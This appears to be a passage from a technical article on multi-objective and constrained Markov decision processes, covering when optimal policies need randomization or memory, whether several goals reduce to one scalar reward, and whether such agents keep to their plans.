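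½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which is infinite. No deterministic policy does as well on both goals, and neither does any finite lottery.

### Limits on randomization in constrained problems

Research on constrained MDPs measures how much a policy randomizes by counting the actions it uses beyond one per state. In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Ross (1989) studied agents that maximize a long-run average reward subject to limits on K long-run average costs, and proved that some optimal memoryless policy randomizes in at most K states. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a *unichain* process, meaning that under any given deterministic memoryless policy, the process eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts.

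The bound comes from a linear program whose unknowns are the long-run fractions of time the agent spends on each action in each state. With |S| states, the program has |S| independent equations that make these fractions consistent, and K more conditions for the cost limits. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than conditions, so here at most |S| + K fractions need to be positive. If the agent keeps visiting every state, each state has at least one positive fraction, which leaves at most K for additional actions.

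Suppose a machine can run fast, making 10 parts an hour and using 8 kilowatts, or slowly, making 4 parts an hour and using 2 kilowatts. Average power must not exceed 4 kilowatts. A deterministic, memoryless policy must therefore always run the machine slowly, which makes 4 parts an hour. A policy that runs it fast with probability 1/3 each hour, and slowly otherwise, uses 4 kilowatts and makes 6 parts an hour on average.

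The machine can achieve the same averages without randomizing by repeating a cycle of one fast hour and two slow ones. Ross proved that with a single constraint, a deterministic "round-robin" policy of this type is always optimal. Ross also conjectured that the same is true of a "steering" policy, which depends on the entire past but needs hardly more storage than a memoryless one.

Feinberg and Shwartz found a similar bound for discounted rewards in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996). If at least one policy satisfies all M constraints, there is an optimal memoryless policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With two constraints, the agent might choose randomly among three actions in one state, or between two actions in each of two states. The result holds even for infinitely many states, if they can be listed, but it requires technical conditions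 on the actions, probabilities and rewards that rule out certain sudden jumps.

A memoryless policy with only one extra action may randomize forever, because it may toss a coin every time it returns to the same state. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore gave a second kind of optimal policy, which becomes deterministic and memoryless after a certain step. Before that step, it may depend on the step number and on chance, but randomization and dependence on time each add at most M actions in total. So the number of constraints limits how much the agent randomizes in any run.

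These bounds agree with the bound for lotteries. One reward and K constraints make d = K + 1 payoffs, so a lottery over d plans has one plan plus one for each constraint. The commuter has an average time to keep low and one punctuality requirement, and so needs two plans.

### One lottery or many coin tosses

Under Kuhn's theorem, an agent can exchange lotteries and coin tosses only if it remembers everything it has observed and done. To replace a lottery, the agent considers at each decision which plans are consistent with its actions so far. The probability of choosing an action is the total probability of the consistent plans that prescribe it, divided by the total probability of all the consistent plans. In the commuter's lottery, both plans are still possible after two failed attempts, so the commuter chooses the train with the probability that the lottery gave the train plan. After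 a third attempt, only the train plan remains, so the commuter never cycles.

Conversely, the agent can make all its coin tosses in advance. Ten tosses, each between two actions, then become a lottery over 2^10 = 1,024 plans.

The equivalence fails if the agent's memory must be finite. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) describes such an agent as a machine with a fixed number of memory states, which can use chance to pick its initial memory state, choose its actions or update its memory. Main and Randour classified these policies by the behavior they can produce, and found that policies that use chance only at the start are the weakest randomized class. For example, a memoryless agent can toss a fair coin forever, but no finite-memory agent that uses chance only at the start can reproduce this behavior.

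Two policies can behave differently and still have the same average payoffs. In the long run, an agent that strictly alternates between two actions spends half its time on each, as does an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin. By Main and Randour's theorem, a short lottery can match the averages of any policy, though it may not reproduce the policy's pattern of behavior. If an agent's utility depends only on averages, the short lottery is as good as the policy it matches, and it is easier for an overseer to check.

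### When memory and chance can replace each other

Randour gives an example of an agent that starts at a central point, visits one of two places, returns, and chooses again. Its goal is to keep visiting both places forever. A deterministic agent without memory fails because it always chooses the same place. One bit of memory is enough to succeed, since the agent can record the last place it visited and alternate. An agent without memory can also succeed by tossing a coin for each choice, which makes it visit both places infinitely often with probability 1.

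Alternating between the two places guarantees a visit to each at least once in every two trips. With a fair coin, the probability of missing a given place ten times in a row is 1/1,024, and there is no limit on how long a gap can be. An overseer who requires a visit to each place at least every ten trips can therefore accept the alternating agent but not the one that tosses a coin.

Remembering the past cannot replace tossing a coin if the agent has observed no random events and cannot alternate between its goals. In another of Randour's examples, an agent chooses once between two places and must reach each with probability at least 1/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin meets both requirements, but a deterministic agent fails because it always reaches the same place, however much it remembers.

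For discounted rewards with the same discount factor for every goal, chance can replace memory completely as far as averages are concerned. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2014), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives*, cite earlier work showing that memoryless policies are enough to reach all Pareto-optimal results in this case. The reason is that the average return depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. Then

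E[G] = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a).

For any policy, there is a memoryless policy with the same average return. It chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b), where x(s, a) is how often the original policy takes a in s. Both policies then divide their visits to each state among the actions in the same proportions. These proportions, the starting state and the transition probabilities determine how often the agent visits each state, so x(s, a) and the average return are the same for both policies.

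In White's one-state task with γ = 0.9, strict alternation gives a return of about (15.8, 14.2). A memoryless agent can match this on average by choosing (3, 0) with probability 10/19 at every step and (0, 3) otherwise. If utility is the smaller of the two average returns, a fair coin does better, because it averages (15, 15).

When goals are measured by long-run averages without discounting, the best policy can require both memory and chance. Suppose an agent starts at site A. At each step it can stay, which yields (1, 0), or move permanently to site B. The move and every step after it yield (0, 1). The utility is the smaller of the two averages.

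- **With a discount factor of 0.9**, a memoryless agent that leaves with probability 1/11 at each step has an average return of (5, 5). The best deterministic plan leaves after seven steps and gives about (5.2, 4.8).
- **With long-run averages**, the same memoryless agent gets (0, 1), because it is certain to leave eventually and its time at A then makes up a vanishing share of the run. So does any deterministic plan that leaves. An agent that never leaves gets (1, 0).

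The agent can achieve long-run averages of (½, ½) by tossing one coin at the start to decide whether to stay forever or leave at once. It has to remember that it has already tossed the coin, because if it tossed again at every step, it would eventually leave. Memoryless agents cannot come close to this result, since the smaller of their two averages is always 0.

Brázdil and colleagues proved that agents that pursue several long-run averages may need both memory and chance even to approximate the best results, but that finite memory is always enough. They also gave a polynomial-time method for finding a policy that achieves any attainable set of averages. Their work corrected an earlier paper's claim that memoryless randomized policies could come arbitrarily close to every Pareto-optimal result. This does not conflict with Ross's theorem, because the two-site example is not unichain. Under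 the policy "always stay", an agent remains at whichever site it starts from, A or B.

The answer changes if the agent's goal concerns single runs. Brázdil and colleagues give the example of a file server where each user has a 20% chance of a 2,000 kB/s connection and an 80% chance of a 20 kB/s connection. The average speed of 416 kB/s may be a good measure for the operator, but a user may care more about the chance of getting at least 1,500 kB/s. If the goal is to maximize the probability that a run's long-run averages all stay above given levels, the agent may need infinite memory to achieve the best value exactly, but a memoryless randomized policy can come as close as desired.

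Chance can also fail to replace memory if the goals have different discount factors. In an example from Main and Randour, the discount factor is 3/4 for the first goal and 1/2 for the second. The agent can work toward the second goal for r rounds and then switch permanently to the first, which gives the payoffs

(1 + 3^r/4^(r−1), 2 − 1/2^(r−1)).

Waiting one round gives (4, 1), two rounds give (3.25, 1.5) and three give about (2.69, 1.75). A lottery between one round and three that matches the 3.25 on the first goal gives only 1.43 on the second. The points lie on a curve that bends outward, so every mixture falls short of it, and the agent can get (3.25, 1.5) only by waiting exactly two rounds. The same is true for every number of rounds r, so the agent has to count them. Since r can be arbitrarily large, no fixed amount of memory is enough to reach all the Pareto-optimal results, even if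 the agent can also toss coins.

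## Could a single ordinary reward produce the same behavior?

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, so an agent would need neither memory nor randomness if a designer could express its several goals as one reward that depends only on the current state and action. According to the *reward hypothesis*, such a reward always exists, because every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward over time. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* disputes this and gives tasks with several goals as one class of counterexamples.

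### Applying the utility function at each step

The simplest candidate for a single reward is the utility of each step's reward vector. The agent then maximizes

E[Σ γ^t u(r_t)].

In the two-step example, every reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4), so every step scores min(4, 0) = 0 and all policies tie. The agent has no reason to balance its first reward with the other one on the second step instead of repeating it.

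If a third action yields (1, 1), it scores 1 and the other two score 0, so the agent always chooses it and ends with (5, 1) or (1, 5). Its ESR is then 1, lower than the 2 it would get by always picking (4, 0). Its SER is also lower than that of a coin toss between the first two actions.

Applying the utility at each step is appropriate if the benefit or harm is immediate. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, but many light impacts do not add up to one severe impact.

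Their work schedule for three employees shows what this criterion can miss. Each day, the agent assigns the employees to three tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. An employee's dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the employee's skill, plus random noise. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
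| Employee 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The utility for daily harm falls steeply around a dose of 25. The utility for monthly and long-run harm falls around a total of 400 over 30 days.

The agent trained on daily harm kept the employees on the tasks that matched their skills. Their daily doses of 17.5, 10 and 8 were all below the daily threshold of 25, but over 30 days they added up to 525, 300 and 240, so employee 1 exceeded the monthly threshold. The ESR agent rotated the employees and sometimes exceeded the daily threshold instead.

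Mertens and colleagues also trained an agent on the product of the daily, monthly and long-run utilities. This agent gave employee 3 the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent did. They concluded that the company needs more staff or better protection. Their search was heuristic, so it may not have found the best schedule. But the conflict between daily and monthly harm follows from the doses in the table, so it does not depend on the learning method.

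### Which objectives reduce to a single reward

Skalse and Abate proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023) that for objectives based on average returns, no single ordinary reward works, however cleverly it is chosen, unless the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of those returns.

Their definition of a reduction allows only the reward to change, from a vector to a single number for each state and action. The states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor must stay the same. The expected return from the new reward must rank all memoryless policies, including randomized ones, exactly as the original objective does. That objective can be any rule that ranks policies by their average returns J₁, …, J_k on the k goals, which includes SER with any utility function.

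The theorem states that if any single reward meets these conditions, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. The proof uses the fact that the return J from a single reward R is a linear function of x(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. If two policies have the same average on every goal, the objective ranks them equally, so R must give them the same return. Thus J can change only when at least one of J₁, …, J_k changes. The possible values of x fill a region that allows small changes in every relevant direction, so the same is true throughout the space around them. Since J is linear and depends only on J₁, …, J_k, it must be a weighted sum of them.

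In the two-step example, suppose a single reward assigns a to the (4, 0) action and b to the (0, 4) action. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them earns (a + b)/2 on average, which cannot exceed both a and b, so tossing the coin can't beat both fixed choices. But it does under SER, where tossing the coin scores 4 and each fixed choice scores 2.

Skalse and Abate applied the theorem to several common objectives. Maximizing the smallest average reduces to maximizing a single reward only if the same goal has the smallest average under every policy, in which case that goal's reward is enough. Maximizing one average subject to a limit on another generally does not reduce to maximizing a single reward, unless the limit makes no difference or no policy can satisfy it.

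A designer might only need a reward that makes the right policy optimal, not one that ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate show that this is much easier. To make any given deterministic memoryless policy optimal, the designer can give a reward of 0 for the actions it prescribes and −1 for all others. But no single reward can make a randomized policy the only optimal one, because the deterministic policies it mixes would be optimal too. In the two-step example, setting a = b makes the coin optimal, along with every other policy.

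They prefer the stricter definition because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. The reward must therefore also rank the imperfect policies that an algorithm might produce.

The two definitions can give different answers when goals are strictly ranked. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses once between (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and cares about the second number only to break ties in the first. The weighted sum 10x + y leads to the right choice, (1, 1), but it misranks some randomized policies. A policy that averages (0.91, 0.09) should rank above one that averages (0.9, 1), yet the first scores 9.19 and the second scores 10. A large enough weight on x corrects this pair but still misranks some pairs whose first numbers are closer together.

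Even so, ranked goals need not make the best policies complicated. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) found that if preferences do not depend on the past, optimal policies for ranked goals keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike optimal policies in constrained MDPs.

### What a larger state can and cannot fix

The theorem does not cover ESR, because ESR is not a function of the average returns. In the two-step example, balancing the two rewards and repeating the first one both give average returns of (4, 4), but their ESRs are 4 and 0. A single reward on the original states still cannot replace ESR in this example, because such a reward always has an optimal memoryless policy, while achieving the best ESR requires memory.

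Adding the accumulated reward c to the state removes the problem, because the reward u(c + r) − u(c) that Kim and colleagues used then ranks policies exactly as ESR does. This doesn't meet Skalse and Abate's definition of a reduction, because it changes the set of states.

A second theorem in the same paper shows why the larger state matters even with one goal. If two rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a positive factor and a constant. A designer therefore cannot make an agent cautious by replacing its reward with one whose total is, for example, the logarithm of the original total. There can be exceptions if the environment allows only some sequences. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each final state, the designer can assign any desired utility at the end. The augmented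 state works similarly because it distinguishes runs with different totals.

Under SER, adding the accumulated reward to the state does not help in general. The agent in the two-step example can then follow any policy in the square of p and q, and the best ones under SER form the diagonal p + q = 1. The return from any single reward is linear in p and q. A linear function that reaches its maximum all along this diagonal must be constant over the whole square, so the reward would give the best and worst policies the same return.

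*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of memoryless policies they can produce. One is the *reward machine*, which uses a finite memory of the run to determine the reward. Another applies a nonlinear function to the average return from one reward. Each can produce rankings that the other cannot, so giving the reward a memory does not substitute for applying a nonlinear function to the average return.

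Another kind of objective adds a bonus or penalty based on the policy's action probabilities. With a bonus for randomness and a = b, tossing a fair coin becomes the only best choice at the second step of the example. But this bonus depends on the probabilities the agent used, not just on the state and the action it took, so it is not an ordinary reward.

### Goals with different discount factors

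A weighted sum is itself no longer enough if the goals discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Work yields 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play yields 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. The value of a plan is the sum of its two discounted totals:

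| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

Seen from the start, playing at step t is worth 0.5 × 0.5^t and working is worth 0.3 × 0.9^t. Playing is worth more at step 0 (0.5 against 0.3), but working is worth more at step 1 (0.27 against 0.25). The weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at each step, or about 19 over five steps. The best plan is therefore to play once and then always work.

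There is only one state, so a memoryless agent can't tell whether it has already played. An agent that reapplies the original weights at every step always prefers play and never switches to work. Its value is 1.00, the lowest in the table.

Pitis proved that this problem is general. The proof uses four axioms:

- The preferences for each goal, and the combined preferences, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. These include the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their ranking unchanged.
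- Preferences are dynamically consistent, so the agent ranks plans for tomorrow the same way today as it will tomorrow.
- If every goal is indifferent between two options, so are the combined preferences. Pitis calls this *Pareto indifference*.
- The method works for any set of valid preferences, and every goal has some influence on the result.

By a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, the first and third axioms make the combined value a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The same weights must apply in every state. But one step into the future, the two goals count for w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. For the agent to rank plans consistently, both weights must have changed by the same factor γ, so

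w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ.

Since neither weight is zero, γ₁ = γ₂. This contradicts the fourth axiom, which allows goals to have different discount factors. If all goals share a discount factor, a single reward is possible.

The conflict disappears if the weights can depend on the past. Pitis adds one number y_i per goal to the state, starting at 1, and multiplies it by γ_i/γ after each step, where γ is the discount factor of the combined reward. The axioms do not determine γ. If γ is 0.9 in the example, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play falls to 0.56 after one step. The reward for play is then worth 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28, less than the 0.3 for work, so the agent switches at the right time.

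If the discount factors are constant, as here, these numbers only measure how many steps have passed. Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the state and action, and then the numbers depend on the path the agent took. Either way, they take much less storage than a full history.

Consistency has a cost of its own, since it gives the preferences at the first step control over all later ones. Pitis therefore proposes *historical discounting*, which gradually restores the current preferences. After each step,

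y_i becomes η × y_i γ_i/γ + (1 − η) × w_i,

where w_i is the weight that goal i would have if the agent started afresh now. With η = 1, the agent keeps fully to its original preferences. With η = 0, it ignores them.

Pitis tested this in a version of the example in which the agent's tastes change over the first ten steps. It comes to enjoy play only if it has not played recently. The last column shows the value of the agent's behavior according to its preferences at the start:

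| η | Behavior | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the agent gives up about 3% of the original value and can still adapt to its new tastes. It also departs from its first plan, so an overseer who knows only that plan would mispredict its actions from the 16th step onward.

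### When a best policy exists

Rodriguez-Soto examined which utility functions guarantee that a best policy exists. Under SER, if the utility function is continuous, then for each starting state some memoryless policy is best, although it may have to be randomized. If the utility is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum, one deterministic memoryless policy is best from every state. Both results are consistent with the limits on single rewards.

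Some discontinuous utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent chooses once between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its utility under SER is x/2 + y, plus 1 if x is above zero. If it chooses (1, 0) with probability p, its utility is 2 − p/2 when p is positive but only 1 when p is zero. Any positive p can therefore be improved by making it smaller, as long as it stays above zero. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because an ordinary finite MDP always has a best policy.

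Another of the theorems shows that if a preference ranks all results consistently and has a best policy in every state, then some utility function has the same best policies. This function applies to whole returns or their averages, so it is not an ordinary per-step reward. The proof also constructs it by giving the best results positive values and all others zero, so the designer would have to know the best results already.

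The two-step example is a counterexample to Rodriguez-Soto's claim about ESR that, for any continuous utility function, some memoryless policy is best among all policies, provided that memoryless policies can produce every return that other policies can. The example meets both conditions: its utility function is continuous, and a memoryless agent that tosses a coin can produce every possible total. Yet with γ = 0.9, balancing the first reward gives an ESR of 3.6, while every memoryless policy gives 1.8. Rodriguez-Soto's proof shows only that one memoryless policy is the best of the memoryless ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Rodriguez-Soto expects that algorithms for ESR will need policies that are not memoryless.

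### The case for keeping a single reward

Defenders of a single reward can point out that the designer decides what to include in the state. An ESR agent faces an ordinary MDP once the state includes the accumulated reward, and an agent with Pitis's weights does once the state includes one number per discount factor. Standard algorithms then apply. The agent still needs memory, but the memory is now an explicit part of the state that an overseer can ask to see.

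The axioms also support a single reward. An agent that maximizes the smaller of two averages violates independence. In the two-step example, it is indifferent between the two fixed choices because both score 2. A mixture of them should therefore also score 2, but it scores 4. An ESR agent that maximizes the smaller total violates Pareto indifference, since it prefers balancing to repeating even though both give each goal the same average. A designer who accepts all the axioms and uses one discount factor must therefore use a weighted sum.

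But some ordinary requirements conflict with these axioms. The machine with a limit on its average power did best by running fast a third of the time, even though the limit forbade running fast all the time. Mixing a forbidden plan with a permitted one was therefore better than the permitted plan alone, which the independence axiom rules out. A designer who wants to keep the axioms would have to replace the limit with a penalty for each unit of power used. Under any fixed penalty, a mixture is never better than both of the plans it combines.

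Including more of the past in the state does not solve this problem. When the first reward in the two-step example is always (2, 2), remembering it cannot replace the coin flip. The designer could add a random number to the state and let a deterministic policy act on it, but that is equivalent to a one-time lottery.

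## Does the agent keep to its plan once part of it has been carried out?

An ESR agent that keeps track of its accumulated reward has no reason to abandon its plan midway, but an SER agent often does. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at every later point the plan leads to. A plan covers every contingency, so a commuter who planned to cycle if she twice failed to catch a train is following her plan when she then cycles. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* defines inconsistency as a change of plan that no new information explains.

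### Why the two criteria differ

Suppose a random event leads to branch 1 with probability p and to branch 2 otherwise. Write G₁ and G₂ for the return vectors of runs that take each branch. Then

ESR = p E[u(G₁)] + (1 − p) E[u(G₂)]

SER = u(p E[G₁] + (1 − p) E[G₂]).

Under ESR, the agent's actions on branch 1 affect only the first term, so the best overall plan includes the best actions for branch 1. An agent that recalculates on reaching branch 1 gets the same answer. Under SER, both branches enter the same utility function, so the best action on branch 1 can depend on what the agent would have done on branch 2, even after branch 2 has become impossible.

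Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) give the general result behind the first case in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*. If an agent minimizes an expected sum of costs plus a final cost, and the random disturbances at different steps are independent, the plan it finds by working backward remains optimal from every later state. ESR fits this form once the state includes the accumulated reward.

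To keep to its plan, the agent must take into account the reward it has already accumulated. Suppose the two-step example has a third action that yields (1, 1). An agent that recalculates after the first step from future rewards alone will choose this action, and its run will have a utility of 1 instead of the planned 4.

Even a perfect record may not help an SER agent. When the third action yields (3, 3) instead, the best plan is to always choose it, for an SER of 5. But suppose the agent first receives (4, 0) and then recalculates, considering only what can still happen. Choosing (3, 3) now leads to (7, 3), with a utility of 3, while choosing (0, 4) leads to (4, 4), with a utility of 4, so the agent switches to (0, 4). After a first reward of (0, 4), it switches to (4, 0) for the same reason. Recalculating therefore lowers its SER from 5 to 4.

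Limits on variance cause similar trouble, because a variance is a nonlinear function of averages. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which an agent first pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and then pays again. If the second payment is always 10, the total is 10 or 20 and its variance is 25. If the limit is below 25, the best plan is to pay 20 after a first payment of 0 and 10 after a first payment of 10, so that the total is always 20. After a first payment of 0, the agent must therefore pay 10 more than it needs to. If it recalculated at that point, it would find that paying 10 for certain has no variance, and it would abandon the plan.

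### A limit that changes on the way

In 1996, Moshe Haviv published an example of this problem in a constrained MDP. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce it with these numbers:

- From the starting state x, the process takes one of two branches with equal chance.
- On one branch, the agent makes no decisions, earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states.
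- On the other branch, the agent reaches state y and chooses between two actions. The safe action earns $10 a step. The risky action earns $20 a step and puts the agent in bad states 10% of the time.
- The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

If the agent plans to take the risky action at y, the expected share is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15, which is above the limit of 0.125. Of the two actions, only the safe one is allowed. But an agent that starts at y can take the risky action, since 0.1 is below the limit, and it earns twice as much that way. An agent that starts at x, reaches y and applies the original limit again will also take the risky action, and so break the limit it planned to keep.

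Haviv saw this as a violation of *Bellman's principle*, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan reaches. Chong and colleagues replied that the rest of the plan is optimal, but for a different problem. Part of the limit has already gone to the branch the agent did not take. If z is the share of time in bad states that remains available at y, then

½ × 0.2 + ½ × z = 0.125,

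so z = 0.05. Under this leftover limit, the agent at y must still choose the safe action. Chong and colleagues proved a general version, in which a plan that meets certain optimality conditions remains optimal at every state it can reach, provided that the limit there is the leftover one. The conditions include a price for each unit of the limited quantity. This price, unlike the limit, stays the same at every state the plan reaches. An agent that pays a fixed price for time in bad states therefore needs no adjustment, because it is maximizing an ordinary single reward.

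The same calculation explains the error in the Space Traders problem, where the learner applied the original 88% requirement at the far planet. Only 90% of ships get that far under the best plan, so the requirement for those ships should have been 0.88/0.9, or about 97.8%. Only the slow route home meets that requirement.

Carpentier and colleagues turned this repair into a method for limits on the average of some final result. They add the current limit to the state. The agent may then tighten the limit after some outcomes of a random event and relax it after others, as long as the average over the outcomes equals the current limit. In Haviv's example, the limit would go from 0.125 to 0.2 on one branch and 0.05 on the other, which still average 0.125. Chow and Pavone use a similar running number, called the "risk-to-go", for a wider class of risk measures. An agent that keeps track of such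 a number can recalculate its plan at any time and still do what it announced.

### Events that can no longer happen

The repair conflicts with a criterion that Alexander Shapiro proposed in 2009. As Chong and colleagues quote it, optimal decisions should not depend on "scenarios which we already know cannot happen". An agent at y knows it will never enter the other branch, yet the only reason it is not allowed to take the risky action is the time it would have spent in bad states there.

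A leftover limit can also become absurdly loose. In an example that Chong and colleagues call "squander or save", a person wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 0.3. The person enters a lottery with a small chance ε of winning. A loser can buy a yacht, which means being broke 40% of the time, or do without it and be broke 20% of the time. A winner can save the money or squander it. The loser must do without the yacht, and this leaves some of the limit unused. With ε = 1/100, the leftover limit for a winner is

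(0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2.

Winning is so unlikely that whatever the winner does barely affects the average. The winner could be broke 100% of the time without exceeding the limit, so the limit has no effect and the winner squanders the money.

Haviv proposed applying the limit to each run instead of the average. This would stop the winner from squandering the money, but in Haviv's example no policy would meet the limit, since half of the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, the limit would then apply only to time spent in bad states after the choice at y. The agent could plan to take the risky action and would still want to take it when it reached y.

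This solution satisfies Shapiro's criterion and keeps the agent consistent, but it changes the requirement. Over all runs, the agent spends 15% of its time in bad states, which exceeds the original limit of 12.5%. That is acceptable if the limit was meant to guide decisions, but not if it was the most harm that the people affected could tolerate. Imposing limits at every point of a run would also avoid the inconsistency, but is stricter.

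### One treat and two children

A desire for fairness can create the same conflict without any explicit limit. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums by describing a choice between giving a good to one person, giving it to another, and tossing a coin to decide. Under a weighted sum, the toss cannot be better than both of the other options. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) adapts the example to a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets the treat, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child without a toss.

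An SER agent that maximizes the smaller of two averages has the same preferences as the mother. Giving the treat to Abigail yields (1, 0) and giving it to Benjamin yields (0, 1), so both have a utility of 0. The toss averages (½, ½) and has a utility of ½. But if the coin lands in Abigail's favor and the mother considers only what can still happen, she faces the same three options, and a toss is again best. She would therefore keep tossing and never hand over the treat.

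An agent that uses a one-time lottery is especially exposed to this problem because it has the whole run to reconsider the result. An agent that instead randomizes immediately before it acts has little time to reconsider.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why a fair person would not toss again. If the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins, Benjamin's overall chance rises to ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ and Abigail's falls to ¼. That removes the equality that justified the first toss. If the mother tossed again after either result, the chances would remain equal, but she would have no reason to stop at two tosses. They consider their explanation compatible with another, that Abigail has a right to the treat once she has won the toss.

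Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case with three people. The decision maker can give the good to the first person, or toss a coin between the other two and impose a small burden on the winner. Someone who cares about spreading chances may prefer the toss. Once the coin has landed, however, giving the good to the first person would avoid the burden. They argue that the decision maker should still give it to the winner, because a fair chance is a benefit in itself, even for the person who loses, and ignoring the result would take that benefit away.

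This answer depends on somebody valuing the chance. It fits the case of children who want a treat better than the case of a machine that must keep its average power use below 4 kilowatts. If the machine's lottery selects a fast hour, drawing again takes no benefit away from anyone.

### The argument for the independence axiom

Many decision theorists fault the mother's preferences themselves, because ranking the toss above both of the options it mixes violates the independence axiom. The main argument for the axiom, from the economist Peter Hammond, combines dynamic consistency with *consequentialism*, which in decision theory means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. Consequentialism in this sense is close to Shapiro's criterion.

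Suppose an agent chooses X over Y when those are its only options, and then faces the same choice within a larger problem, where it reaches the choice with probability p and otherwise receives Z. By consequentialism, the agent still chooses X when it gets there. By dynamic consistency, it must also have ranked the plan "X if I get there, otherwise Z" at least as high as the same plan with Y in place of X, which is what independence requires. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, state the full theorem: an agent that satisfies both conditions, and whose preferences over lotteries are continuous and favor better chances of better prizes, maximizes expected utility.

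Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that agents who violate the axiom can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. The argument works against the SER agent that maximizes the smaller of two averages:

- The agent owns a lottery that pays (8, 0) or (0, 8) with equal chance. The average is (4, 4), so its utility is 4.
- If the lottery pays (0, 8), a trader will offer to exchange this for (3, 3). At that point, (0, 8) has a utility of 0 and (3, 3) has a utility of 3, so the agent would accept.
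- The agent foresees this. An equal chance of (8, 0) and (3, 3) averages (5.5, 1.5), which has a utility of only 1.5.
- Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel the later exchange for a fee of 1 on each goal. The agent's average would then be (3, 3), with a utility of 3, so it pays.

The agent could have kept its lottery for free by refusing both offers, but it pays because it knows it would accept the second one.

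Hammond's theorem leaves room for a weaker form of consequentialism, and Gul and Lantto examined one. Suppose an agent has an optimal plan that leads to a particular lottery, and later faces a choice between that lottery and others that were also available at the start. The weaker condition requires only that choosing the planned lottery is still optimal. They proved that, for consistent agents of the kind described above, this condition is equivalent to *betweenness*, meaning that an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

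Betweenness allows many preferences that independence rules out, but it does not allow a strict preference for tossing a coin between equally good options. The SER agent in the original two-step example has this preference, so it violates betweenness as well as independence. Gul and Lantto acknowledge that the mother also violates betweenness, but they set her case aside as a matter of fairness that may have little relevance to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

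### Keeping the plan without the axiom

Machina rejects consequentialism. According to Lotito, Machina regards a risk that the agent has already borne as "consumed" but still relevant. The agent should therefore use the preferences it had at the start when it later compares complete plans, including the branches that did not happen.

In the two-step example with the (3, 3) action, suppose the agent has received (4, 0) and is considering a switch to (0, 4). If it switches, runs on this branch total (4, 4), while runs on the other branch still total (3, 7). The average is (3.5, 5.5), which has a utility of 3.5. The agent keeps to its plan because doing so has a utility of 5. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* notes that, on this view, later choices are always consistent with earlier ones because later preferences are derived from earlier ones. To choose this way, the agent must remember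 both what happened and what might have happened instead.

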